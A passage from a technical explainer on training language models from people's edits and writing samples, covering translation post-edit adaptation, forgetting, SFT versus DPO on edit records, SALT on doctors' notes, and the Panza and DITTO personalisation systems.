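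Past examples worked better for format in both of Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' studies, while written preferences worked better for tone, such as being sharply critical. Using both worked best. However, examples make the system harder to correct, because a user can read the five old emails in the prompt but can't easily tell which of their features the model will copy.

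## Translators whose corrections retrain the system

CIPHER keeps a person's preferences in the prompt, but by 2017 machine-translation researchers were already using translators' edits to update a model's weights while the translators were still working on the document. Many professional translators work by post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft sentence by sentence, so an ordinary day's work produces hundreds of edit records. These studies used small networks that could only translate, and current language models may behave differently. But the studies are still some of the best evidence of what happens when real people's edits change the weights.

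### One correction, one update

The system goes through the same steps for every sentence. The model drafts a translation of the source sentence *x*<sub>t</sub>, the translator corrects the draft to produce *y′*<sub>t</sub>, and the software trains the model on that pair before it drafts the next sentence:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y'_t \mid x_t, \theta_t)$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *p* is the probability the model gives to the corrected translation, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. This is SFT on one example at a time. The rejected draft doesn't appear in the formula, so the model isn't directly trained to avoid it.

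The model has to update quickly, or the translator has to wait. *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, connected to standard translation software, that drafted a sentence in 0.23 seconds and updated the model in 0.45 seconds.

Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2017), in *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, give an example from a patent for a cutting device. The model translated "blades" into German as *Schaufeln*, a word for the blades of shovels and turbines. The post-editor changed it to *Klingen*, meaning cutting blades, and the model used *Klinge* in the next sentence. It also overused the new word, so that only the blade rotates in its draft, while in the source the whole knife arrangement does. The draft was still better than the one from a model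 without updates, which had the product rotating and left out the cutting.

An early study by Turchi, Negri and colleagues (2017), *Continuous Learning from Human Post-Edits for Neural Machine Translation*, compared several ways of updating a translation model as corrections arrive. One trained the model on each correction after the translator made it. Another trained it on similar sentences from existing data before it translated each new sentence. In two language pairs, updating the model gave significantly better translations than leaving it fixed. But the corrections had been collected beforehand, so the study couldn't show whether translators would work differently with better drafts.

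### Fewer edits, but little time saved

Karimova and colleagues tested this kind of retraining with 29 master's students of translation. The students corrected German drafts of 2,209 sentences from English patent titles and abstracts. Two students worked on each document, one with a model that learned from the corrections and one with a fixed model.

The table uses two standard measures, translation edit rate (TER) and BLEU. TER is the number of edits as a percentage of the length of the reference text, where moving a phrase counts as one edit. BLEU scores the overlap of short word sequences with a reference text from 0 to 100. The values are statistical estimates that allow for differences between students and between sentences.

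| | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| TER, draft and student's version | 35.5% | 30.5% |
| BLEU, draft and student's version | 47.2 | 53.9 |
| Keystrokes and clicks per sentence | 73 | 61 |
| Student's rating of the draft, out of 100 | 44 | 50 |
| BLEU, draft and published translation | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| Time per character, in milliseconds | 812 | 782 |

All these differences except the one in time were statistically significant. Students were about 29% faster on the fifth day than on the first, whichever model they used, so practice mattered much more than the 4% difference between models.

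The small gain against the published translations is better than it looks. A sentence can be translated well in many ways, so even the versions that students produced with the fixed model scored only 22.8 against the published ones. The updated model's drafts were about as close to the published wording as those student versions.

For *A User Study of the Incremental Learning in NMT* (2020), Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues had six professionals, including the three from their 2019 study, translate descriptions of medical equipment from English into Spanish. TER fell from 39.5% to 32.8% on one document and from 36.2% to 34.3% on the other.

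The effect on speed is harder to judge. All six people worked on the same document first, three with the updated model and three with the fixed one. The three who got the updated model second were 13%, 29% and 42% faster with it. Of the three who got it first, one was 7% faster with it, one took the same time and one was 26% slower. Practice probably explains much of the difference between the groups. Averaging the two groups cancels the effect of the order and leaves a time saving of about 13%, which is encouraging but uncertain with so few people.

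Translators also reported that the updated model sometimes "forgot" technical terms and produced words that don't exist in Spanish, such as "absolvido". In Domingo and colleagues' counts, the updated model produced an average of 4.7 made-up words per translator on the first document, compared with 3 for the fixed model, and 12.3 compared with 8 on the second. These counts don't support their conclusion that both models made up words about equally often. Fewer than 1% of words were affected with either model.

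In the 2019 study, all three translators correctly guessed which model had been learning from them. They noticed that it picked up product names, vocabulary and grammatical structures from one sentence to the next, so they mostly had to correct style. These are only three people's impressions, but they suggest that terminology is much easier for a model to learn from corrections than style is.

### A small set of weights for each translator

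A company with many translators can't easily keep a full model for each one. Wuebker, Simianer and DeNero (2018), in *Compact Personalized Models for Neural Machine Translation*, describe a cheaper method developed at Lilt, which makes translation software. Every translator shares one base model, and the system stores only the differences for each person:

$$W = W_b + W_u$$

*W*<sub>b</sub> is a block of weights in the shared model, and *W*<sub>u</sub> is one user's changes to it. During training, a penalty pushes whole blocks of changes to zero, so the system doesn't have to store them. The result is similar to a LoRA adapter, although the two methods save space in different ways.

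The full model had about 36 million weights, and the personal part was about a quarter of that size. Training all the weights raised the average BLEU score across six language pairs from 23.9 to 39.4. The compact personal models reached 38.2, so they kept most of the gain.

These gains are much larger than those in the user studies, but they come partly from first training the models on 8,000 to 10,000 segments of the user's earlier translations. The models then trained on stored translations, used in place of new corrections.

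Repetition in the text seems to matter a great deal. In four English–German tests, the two most repetitive texts gained 10.8 and 15.6 points with compact models, while the other two gained 1.7 and 6.4. One of the less repetitive texts consisted of unconnected sentences, so a correction to one was of little use to the next. Training all the weights on the user's earlier translations raised the score on that text from 32.7 to 44.2, but adding sentence-by-sentence updates lowered it to 41.8.

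### Why free writing is harder

Translation is close to an ideal setting for learning from edits. The source text determines what the translation should mean, so the English patent shows that *Schaufeln* was wrong. But an edit to an email may only reflect a change of plan, which the model can't infer from the prompt.

Technical documents repeat the same terms, so one correction can improve several later drafts. A person's emails and essays repeat some habits of style, but their subjects and situations vary much more, so a system learning from edits to them would need to recognise what two quite different edits have in common.

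A translator is also supposed to check every sentence, so leaving one unchanged shows at least some approval. Unchanged sentences in free writing are weaker evidence of approval, as the edited vows and apologies showed.

### What adapted models forgot

The user studies measured quality on the documents that people were translating. Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, looked at what happens to other text. They trained general translation models further on patent abstracts, then tested them on general material such as news and film subtitles. The table gives BLEU scores on the general material:

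| Translation | Before patents | After patents | After patents, with EWC | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 24.2 | 5.7 | 16.2 | 57% |
| German to English | 29.6 | 10.0 | 26.6 | 85% |
| English to Russian | 23.3 | 8.1 | 16.8 | 57% |
| Russian to English | 28.6 | 10.4 | 21.5 | 61% |
| English to Chinese | 39.5 | 6.1 | 24.1 | 54% |
| Chinese to English | 43.5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 56% |

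Ordinary fine-tuning removed between 64% and 85% of the general score. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) avoided more than half of that loss without making the patent translations worse. It adds a penalty to the training loss *L*:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{patents}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

*F*<sub>i</sub> estimates how sensitive general translation is to weight *i*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *F*<sub>i</sub> is 10, moving the weight by 0.1 adds 0.1*λ* to the loss; if *F*<sub>i</sub> is 0.1, moving it by 1 adds the same amount. The model can therefore learn about patents mainly through weights that matter less for other text.

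A penalty that treats all weights alike is simpler than EWC and can work nearly as well when the two kinds of text are similar. In *Domain Adaptive Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), training a health model on biomedical text lowered its score on health text from 35.9 to 30.3. It scored 35.1 with the simpler penalty and 35.2 with EWC. Both penalties also slightly improved the biomedical translations.

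A model's BLEU score can fall simply because the model has switched to different but equally good words. Saunders and DeNeefe (2024), in *Domain adapted machine translation*, checked which words changed after they adapted models to eight kinds of text. Scores on general text fell by between 2.0 and 22.3 points. Some changes were harmless, such as "autumn" becoming "fall", but others were wrong. A model trained on medical text replaced "billion" with "million", and one trained on the Koran replaced "week" with "month".

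The Koran model also changed "England" to "United Kingdom" in 10 of 14 cases. "England" never appears in its training text, but "united" and "kingdom" appear separately. Saunders and DeNeefe found that forgetting depended strongly on how much of the general vocabulary the new training text covered. Mixing in a small set of general sentences chosen to cover more of that vocabulary reduced forgetting significantly. A translator's corrections, or one person's emails, would also cover only a small part of the language.

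These experiments used far more text than a translator produces in a day. Even the smallest patent collection had about 800,000 English words, roughly 300 times as many as the longer document in Domingo and colleagues' studies. But learning from single corrections requires a high learning rate, which can lower translation quality. In *Online Learning over Time in Adaptive Neural Machine Translation*, Etchegoyhen, Ponce and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 corrections in a row and found that quality tended to decline as updates accumulated. With one training method and a high learning rate, it dropped sharply after only 100. Lower rates were safer but made the first corrections less useful.

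Etchegoyhen and colleagues suggest using immediate updates for a limited time, then returning to an earlier copy of the model and training it on all the corrections together. This keeps the translator's corrections but discards the damage from the individual updates. In their tests, training on the corrections together nearly always preserved quality on unrelated text better than immediate updates did.

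Lilt's separate weights keep these changes from affecting other translators, but a person's own model may still get worse at handling unfamiliar text, which Wuebker and colleagues didn't test. Someone who has spent months translating patents might get worse drafts for a news article unless the software switches off the personal weights or keeps a separate set for each kind of work.

### Corrections written by other models

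Some recent translation systems are trained on corrections made by other models. *North Small Translate* (2026) calls human post-edits scarce and hard to scale. To make training data, its developers had one model draft translations and a stronger language model correct them. They trained their own model on the results, partly so that it could repair drafts itself. *LangMark* (2025) is a multilingual dataset for this kind of automatic post-editing.

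Using a stronger model to produce the examples makes it much easier to collect enough of them, but the trained model then learns to translate like the stronger model, which may differ from how a particular translator would do it. Human corrections are still valuable for terms and preferences that a general model can't supply, such as a client's name for its own product. With a language model, software can also retrieve those corrections and put them in the prompt instead of training on them.

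## Three ways to fine-tune on the same user edits

The translation systems trained on each corrected sentence and did not use the rejected draft. Misra and colleagues compare that kind of SFT with two other methods, DPO, which uses the draft and its edit as a preference pair, and reinforcement learning, which uses the edit as a penalty. They work out mathematically when each method should succeed, then test some of the methods on simulated users.

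### Three objectives from one record

Suppose there are *n* edit records. In record *i*, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the prompt, *y*<sub>i</sub> the draft and *y′*<sub>i</sub> the edited version. *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model being trained writes *y* given *x*, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability for the reference model, which wrote the drafts.

SFT looks for the model that gives the edited texts the highest average log-probability:

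$$\max_\pi\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

DPO uses both texts. For each one, it compares the probability now with the probability before training, as a log-ratio:

$$\ell(x, y) = \ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training then tries to raise the edited text's log-ratio above the draft's:

$$\max_\pi\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(x_i, y'_i) - \beta\,\ell(x_i, y_i)\big)$$

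The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−z</sup>) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how much the two log-ratios must change for DPO to satisfy the preference.

Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of the edited email from 0 to +2 and lowered that of the draft from 0 to −3. The edited email is now about 7 times as likely as before, and the draft is about a twentieth as likely. With *β* = 0.1, the term in brackets is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, *σ*(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss for this pair is −ln 0.62, or 0.47. Before training, the loss was 0.69.

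The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, although the edited email would then be less likely than before training. DPO can therefore reach a low loss while making both texts less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other texts that nobody has looked at. A draft that the user left alone also gives DPO no training signal, because the two log-ratios are then always equal, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate that draft.

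The third method first trains a cost model *f* to predict the edit distance *c*<sub>i</sub> from the prompt and the draft:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i\right)^2$$

Reinforcement learning then looks for a model whose drafts have a low predicted cost:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat f(x, y) + \beta\,\ell(x, y)\big]$$

The second term uses the same log-ratio as DPO, and its average is *β* times the KL divergence from the reference model. This method ignores what the user wrote and uses only the amount of editing, but it can score new drafts that nobody has edited. Those scores may be wrong, so the version that Misra and colleagues analyse uses the highest cost predicted by any cost model that fits the data reasonably well. A draft unlike anything in the records therefore gets a high cost.

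### Assuming that edits lead to an optimum

To compare the methods, Misra and colleagues need to say what the ideal model would be. If *c*(*x*, *y*) is the average amount of editing that draft *y* would need, the model with the best balance of low cost and closeness to the reference model is

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the formula for sycophancy, with cost in place of reward. But here a larger *β* keeps the model closer to the reference, whereas in that formula it made the training stronger.

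They then assume that users edit towards this optimum. If *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that a user turns *y* into *y′*, the balance equation is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the optimum for one user is to start 10% of emails with a pleasantry. The user must then be nine times as likely to delete a pleasantry from an email that has one as to add one to an email that doesn't. For example, a user who deletes 80% of pleasantries must add one to about 9% of the emails without them.

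The second half of the assumption is that the user will edit any draft into the single best response with probability at least *γ*. *γ* is high for a strong editor, who often fixes everything at once, and low for a weak editor, who improves the draft a little and sends it.

The proofs rely on the balance equation, but it describes an unusual user. Someone who always deletes pleasantries and never adds one doesn't satisfy it, because the formula for the optimum gives some probability to everything the reference model might write. To show that the assumption can hold, Misra and colleagues construct an even less realistic user, who replaces every draft with a random text from a fixed set, whatever the draft was. Real editing, by contrast, usually keeps most of the draft. Such idealisations are normal in the theory of preference learning, but the results are better treated as a guide to what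 might go wrong than as guarantees.

### What one round of editing achieves

Under these assumptions, each round of editing brings the text closer to the optimum by a fixed proportion. Misra and colleagues prove this as a contraction lemma:

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_\star \rVert_{\text{TV}} \le (1 - \gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi_\star \rVert_{\text{TV}}$$

Here *q* ∘ *π* is the distribution of finished texts when the model drafts and the user edits. TV is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text is possible under both.

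If the model writes a pleasantry 60% of the time and the user's optimum is 10%, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. After one pass, a strong editor with *γ* = 0.8 leaves a distance of at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A weak editor with *γ* = 0.1 may leave as much as 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the edited emails could be almost as far from the optimum as the drafts.

SFT copies the edited emails, so it also copies whatever the editor left unfixed. More records of the same kind don't help, because they only give the model a more accurate picture of half-fixed emails. DPO learns from the direction of the edits, which is the same for both editors. The table works through the pleasantry example for a strong editor who deletes 80% of pleasantries and a weak one who deletes 10%, assuming unlimited data:

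| | Strong editor | Weak editor |
|---|---|---|
| Records where the user deletes a pleasantry | 48% | 6% |
| Records where the user adds one | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Deletions as a share of these changes | 93% | 93% |
| Emails with a pleasantry after SFT | 16% | 54% |
| Emails with a pleasantry after DPO | 10% | 10% |

The weak editor makes an eighth as many changes, so DPO needs many more records to learn the 93% accurately. But DPO reaches the optimum with enough records, while SFT stays at 54%.

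The 10% figure assumes *β* = 1 in the DPO formula, as in the proofs, but the experiments used 0.1 or 0.5. With *β* = 0.5, a fully trained model in this example would write a pleasantry less than 1% of the time, and with 0.1 practically never. DPO can therefore overshoot a mild preference and train the model to almost never write something the user would sometimes keep.

Repeating SFT can also bring the model closer to the optimum. If a company trains on the edits, releases the new model, collects fresh edits and trains again, each cycle shrinks the distance by the same proportion. For the weak editor, the limit would fall from 0.5 to below 0.1 after 16 cycles, ignoring training errors. Misra and colleagues didn't test a procedure like this, but they prove that it approaches the optimum as long as each cycle uses more edits than the last.

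### What DPO and the cost method need instead

DPO has its own condition, which is that the records must cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. For a pair of texts, let *e*<sub>π</sub> be the model's error, meaning how far its log-odds between the two texts are from those of the optimum. Misra and colleagues require a constant *C* such that, for every model the training could produce,

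$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{Q_\pi}\left[e_\pi\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{Q_{\text{ref}}}\left[e_\pi\right]} \le C$$

*Q*<sub>π</sub> pairs a text from the trained model with one from the optimum, and *Q*<sub>ref</sub> pairs a text from the reference model with one from the optimum. A small *C* means that a model with small errors on the recorded drafts will also have small errors on its own. According to the proof, the number of records needed grows with *C*². (The theorem in the main text has *C* without the square.)

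The condition fails if training can lead the model to write something that appears in neither the drafts nor the edits. For example, if the model starts repeating a sentence endlessly, no preference pair penalizes it, because no record contains such a draft. Misra and colleagues expect *C* to be small as long as the model stays near the reference.

The main advantage of the cost method is that it doesn't rely on the balance equation. It needs costs that are simple enough to predict, and a reference model that already writes good drafts reasonably often. The average of (*π*<sub>⋆</sub>/*π*<sub>ref</sub>)² over the reference model's drafts measures how rare good drafts are. It is about 2 in the pleasantry example, where 40% of drafts already lack a pleasantry, and would be about 81 if only 1% did. Loom users have much the same problem with text the model seldom writes.

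### Twenty thousand simulated edits

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on the summary and email tasks from Gao and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the writing assistant, and a much larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. They collected 20,000 edit records for summaries and 10,000 for emails from each of two simulated users, one strong and one weak. The strong user applied every preference that fitted the source, such as "brief" and "bullet points". The weak user applied only some of those preferences, chosen at random each time.

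Each trained model then handled 200 new requests. The strong user did all the editing in this test, even for models trained on the weak user's edits. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, over three runs:

| | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
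| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The early ensemble is one model trained on the sum of the DPO and SFT objectives, with a weight *λ* on the SFT term. The paper presents this sum as something to minimise, but both terms should be maximised. The late ensemble switches between the trained models during the test.

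The SFT results for summaries fit the theory well. Training on the strong user's edits nearly halved the amount of editing, while training on the weak user's edits made almost no difference, although that result varied a lot between runs (±0.19). For emails, it hardly mattered which user supplied the edits.

The DPO results are harder to explain. DPO scored 1.08 on the strong user's summaries, worse than no fine-tuning, and 0.83 on the weak user's. A score above 1 means the user must have added a good deal of text as well as replacing what was there. In theory, a strong editor should suit DPO at least as well as a weak one, since more of the records contain useful changes. Misra and colleagues conclude that neither SFT nor DPO is clearly better when the user is strong, but they don't explain why DPO made the summaries worse.

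The researchers report that DPO and the early ensemble both tended to repeat text until they hit the 1,000-token limit. To fix this, they cut off any output, from any method, once it had repeated itself for 200 characters. All the scores in the table are therefore for trimmed drafts. They don't say how often trimming was necessary or what the scores were without it.

This could be an example of the coverage problem, since neither the drafts nor the edits would have contained such loops. They chose the training settings that gave the highest probability to 200 held-out edited texts, which wouldn't have caught the loops because the model doesn't have to write anything in that test. The repetition is also a clear case of drift, because no simulated user had asked for it.

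On summaries, the early ensemble, which combines the objectives, cut editing by 78% for the strong user, far more than SFT or DPO alone. The SFT part keeps the edited texts likely, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee, and this may explain the difference. On emails with a weak user, however, the early ensemble did no better than the untrained model, while DPO cut editing by about a third. Misra and colleagues suggest that a poor choice of *λ* might be the cause.

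They also repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B as the user, without retraining. The general pattern was the same, and DPO on the strong user's summaries was again worse than no fine-tuning (0.97 against 0.85). This shows that the results don't depend on the habits of one simulated editor. But both editors followed the same written preferences, so the test doesn't show how the models would perform for a person with different tastes.

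### A bandit that picks a model

The late ensemble treats the choice among the SFT, DPO and early-ensemble models as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. It tries each model once. After that, it gives each model *m* a score before every request and uses the one with the lowest:

$$\bar c_m - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_m}}$$

Here *c̄*<sub>m</sub> is the average cost of model *m*'s drafts so far, *N*<sub>m</sub> is the number of times that model has been used, *t* is the number of the current request, and *α* sets how much the method explores. The second term is large for models that have been used only a few times, so the method tries them again.

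Suppose that, with *α* = 150, the first 100 requests have gone like this:

| Model | Times used | Average edits per draft | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20 | 70 | −2 |
| DPO | 20 | 90 | 18 |
| Early ensemble | 60 | 40 | −1.6 |

The method uses the SFT model next, even though the early ensemble has the best average, because 20 trials might have been unlucky. If the next few SFT drafts also need 70 edits, the SFT model's score rises and the method returns to the early ensemble.

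For summaries, the late ensemble got fairly close to the best model, and the difference comes from trying the other models. A real user would have to fix the bad drafts from those trials. The method also ignores the content of the request, so it can't learn to use one model for letters and another for notes.

Misra and colleagues recommend the late ensemble because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method. They report a gap of 0.159 for the late ensemble and 0.161 for the early one, which is no real difference given how much the runs varied. The averages in the results table show a larger advantage for the late ensemble, with a worst gap of 0.08 against 0.15 for the early one.

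For emails with a strong user, the bandit did worse than choosing among the three models at random would be expected to do. It scored 0.42, while random choice should average about 0.37. The runs varied by ±0.11, so this might be chance, but the same thing happened with the Llama user (0.31 against 0.29). One possible cause is that the bandit seems to have minimised a slightly different measure from the one in the table. Misra and colleagues set *α* to 150 because that was roughly the untrained model's average edit cost, so the bandit was presumably counting raw edits, while the table divides by the length of the draft. A model that writes short drafts can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

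### What the experiment leaves open

Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost method because they found it too difficult to implement, so their results don't show how it compares with the other two. They also didn't include CIPHER or any other method that puts preferences in the prompt. It would be useful to know whether fine-tuning on 10,000 records works better than putting a few phrases in the prompt, particularly since someone who edits 20 emails a day would need 500 days to produce that many records.

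Every user was a language model following a written list of preferences, and edit distance was the only measure of success. No one tested the trained models on unrelated tasks, so nobody knows whether they got worse at arithmetic, for example, or more likely to agree with users. No one checked the facts in the summaries either, so a draft with the right format but a missing fact would score well unless the simulated user restored the fact.

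The sample outputs show another kind of drift. One simulated user wanted foreshadowing and emojis, but the early ensemble produced a list of questions and answers. Another wanted questions and answers but got an ordinary summary. The model had learned several styles in a single set of weights and sometimes used the wrong one, much as CIPHER did when it retrieved a preference from the wrong source.

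### Training on doctors' edits

An earlier study, *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), did use real edits. Software at the company Abridge drafted notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and doctors and scribes corrected the notes as part of their normal work. The training set was small, with 1,279 passages from 70 notes by seven physicians.

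SALT lines up the draft with the edited version word by word. When a doctor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", training lowers the probability of "takes", "one" and "daily" and raises that of "doesn't want to take". It also reinforces "patient" and "aspirin", which the doctor kept. The penalty for a deleted word is −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives it. This is 0.92 when *p* is 0.6 but only 0.11 when *p* is 0.1, so training does little to push a word's probability all the way to zero.

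Yao and colleagues also measured forgetting, by testing the models on the kind of summaries they had originally learned to write. The scores are for ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of single words with a reference text from 0 to 100:

| Training | Edited notes | Original summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on edits | – | 36.1 |
| SFT on the edited notes | 57.8 | 34.3 |
| SALT | 58.4 | 34.8 |
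| SFT, with some of the old training data mixed in | 59.6 | 35.6 |
| SALT on both the edits and the old data | 60.4 | 36.3 |

SFT lost 1.8 points on the original summaries, and mixing in one old example for every two new ones recovered most of that loss. Mixing also improved the results on the edited notes, so in this case there was no trade-off between learning the edits and keeping the old skill. To use SALT on the old data, Yao and colleagues treated each human-written summary as an edit of the model's draft. The original summaries are also medical, so this test doesn't measure the effect on more distant tasks.

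Yao and colleagues compared SALT with DPO on GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. SALT had the best overlap scores. They write that DPO did better than plain SFT, but in their results it was ahead on some overlap measures and behind on others. They attribute DPO's weakness to the way it penalises the whole draft when the user has changed only a few words (about 6% in their data).

That explanation is partly right. Any words before the first change have the same probability in both versions, so they cancel out of the DPO formula. After the first change, the same words follow different text, so their probabilities no longer cancel exactly. In the budget email, the deleted pleasantry comes first, so DPO treats all the good sentences after it as part of the rejected draft. If the user had deleted only the closing line, everything before it would have cancelled.

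A related problem with plain SFT is that training on the edited notes also makes the drafts more likely, because the two versions share most of their words. In 63% of test pairs, SFT didn't raise the edited version's probability more than the draft's, compared with 41% for SALT.

### When the user knows more than the model

Real edits can add information that the model didn't have, which neither simulated users nor the balance equation accounts for. *Actionable Feedback* examined 30,000 real consultations and estimates that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one such addition. For example, a doctor might add a test result that arrived later. SFT on that note trains the model to write down test results it wasn't given.

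The real notes were confidential, so the researchers ran their training experiment on imitations. Three small models drafted hospital discharge summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for the same patient. After fine-tuning on the edited versions, all three models covered more of what clinicians would include, but they also made more unsupported claims. Their accuracy scores on a five-point scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94, from 2.92 to 1.95 and from 2.32 to 2.14. A measure of similarity to the clinicians' summaries would have reflected the better coverage but not the drop in accuracy.

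The remedy was to find the unsupported edits and undo them before training. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the model trained on the raw edits less faithful to the records than the untrained model. They judged the model trained without the unsupported edits at least as faithful as the untrained model in nine cases.

The researchers also tried removing personal edits, such as a preference for bullet points, because they wanted a model that suited every clinician. GPT-5.5 was poor at recognising these edits: it agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25, though the experts were unanimous on only 16. Anyone who wants a model to learn one person's style has to make the same distinction, but to keep the personal edits. A mistake would teach the model a stranger's correction or a fact it has no access to.

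## Models fine-tuned on one person's writing

Few people have edit records to train on, but many have years of sent emails or finished reports. These archives lack the prompts and model drafts that edit records contain. Three systems fill in the missing parts. Panza has a language model write the prompts, and InMyStyle has several models write the drafts. DITTO asks the person for a few prompts and finished texts, then treats the model's own outputs as rejected drafts.

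### Panza: working back from emails to instructions

In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) describe an email assistant that runs on the user's own computer. They use reverse instructions, in which a language model reads each email the user has sent and writes an instruction that could have produced it. They then train a small model, usually Llama 3 8B, with ordinary SFT to write each email from its instruction.

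Fine-tuning on a person's emails works only if the instruction paired with each email contains everything the email says. In one email, the user told Cheryl that her proposal looked good and suggested discussing it the next day. The instruction Llama wrote for this email included both points, but Mistral 7B's left out the praise. A model trained on Mistral's version would learn to praise proposals without being told to. Doctors' edits caused the same problem when they added facts that the model hadn't seen.

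Panza also searches the archive for similar emails and adds them to the prompt. At first this made the content less accurate, apparently because the model copied too much from the old emails. Including retrieved emails during training as well helped the model ignore irrelevant ones.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested Panza on the emails of four Enron employees and five volunteers, who had 150 to 742 emails each. They measured style with MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and gives a score near 1 when they are very similar. For a volunteer called David, Llama scored 0.009 without fine-tuning, 0.017 with retrieval and 0.999 after fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored below 0.01 for two other volunteers, even with their whole email history in the prompt.

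The size of that difference is a little misleading because untrained Llama wrote long emails with placeholders such as "[Your Name]". A model could look much more like David just by being brief and signing his name. His test set also had only about 33 emails. Better evidence of personal style is that each fine-tuned model scored at least 0.6 on its own user's emails and close to 0 on everyone else's.

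Panza needs little data. With 25 emails, the models reached about 90% of their full BLEU score and 85% of their full MAUVE score. BLEU stopped improving at 75 to 100 emails, although MAUVE still rose.

Three small studies tested the emails on people:

- Six volunteers rated emails from models trained on their own archives. The best version of Panza averaged 2.65 out of 3 for usefulness, compared with 2.10 for Llama with retrieval. Two volunteers gave Llama higher ratings than either version of Panza on the standard prompts.
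- In three groups of four acquaintances, people matched emails to four models: two trained on members of the group, one trained on a stranger and one untrained. They identified the two familiar styles 64% of the time. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compare this with 25% for guessing, but someone who had ruled out the other two models would get 50% by guessing. One group did much better than that (77%), and another averaged about 50%.
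- Acquaintances of five users looked for emails that a bot might have written. They suspected 24% of the genuine emails, 28% of Panza's, 32% of those from a Panza model trained on only 75 emails, and 64% of Llama's. Each figure comes from 25 emails.

The last result means that a thief with 75 leaked emails could imitate the person who wrote them. Nicolicioiu and colleagues recommend digital signatures as a defence.

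### DITTO: preferring the person's text to the model's

Panza needs dozens of emails, while DITTO needs fewer than ten examples. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, call each example a demonstration. It consists of a prompt and a text that the person wrote or edited to their satisfaction. With seven demonstrations, training goes like this:

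1. The software briefly trains the model on the seven texts with SFT, stopping early to avoid overfitting.
2. The model writes ten new texts for each of the seven prompts.
3. The software pairs each new text with the person's text for the same prompt and marks the person's as better. This gives 70 preference pairs.
4. It trains the model on these pairs with DPO for ten steps.
5. The updated model writes 70 more texts, and the cycle repeats.

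Suppose a person writes blunt emails, while the model opens its emails with a pleasantry and ends them with a formal sign-off. The first round of training makes both habits less likely. If the pleasantry disappears but the sign-off remains, the next round's pairs will differ mainly in the sign-off, so training can focus on that. In one test, DITTO's win rate against other methods was 70.1% when the model kept writing new texts during training and 57.3% when it wrote them all at the start.

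Most of the pairs in each training batch compare the person's text with the latest model's. About 20% compare it with an earlier model's text, and 10% compare a later model's text with an earlier one's, on the assumption that the model is improving. With the published settings, seven demonstrations produce about 280 pairs that include the person's text, and nobody has to label them. However, DITTO counts every text the model writes as worse than the person's, including any that the person would happily have sent.

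Shaikh and colleagues trained models on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors. GPT-4 then judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77.1% of these comparisons on average, SFT 65.3%, and GPT-4 with the same examples in its prompt 58.8%. To check GPT-4's judgment, they had it tell pairs of human authors apart, and it was right 82% of the time.

They also ran a study with 16 people, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting models. Each person supplied four demonstrations, which they could write from scratch or make by editing GPT-4's drafts. They then compared emails on new topics without knowing which method had produced them:

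| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT on the same demonstrations | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

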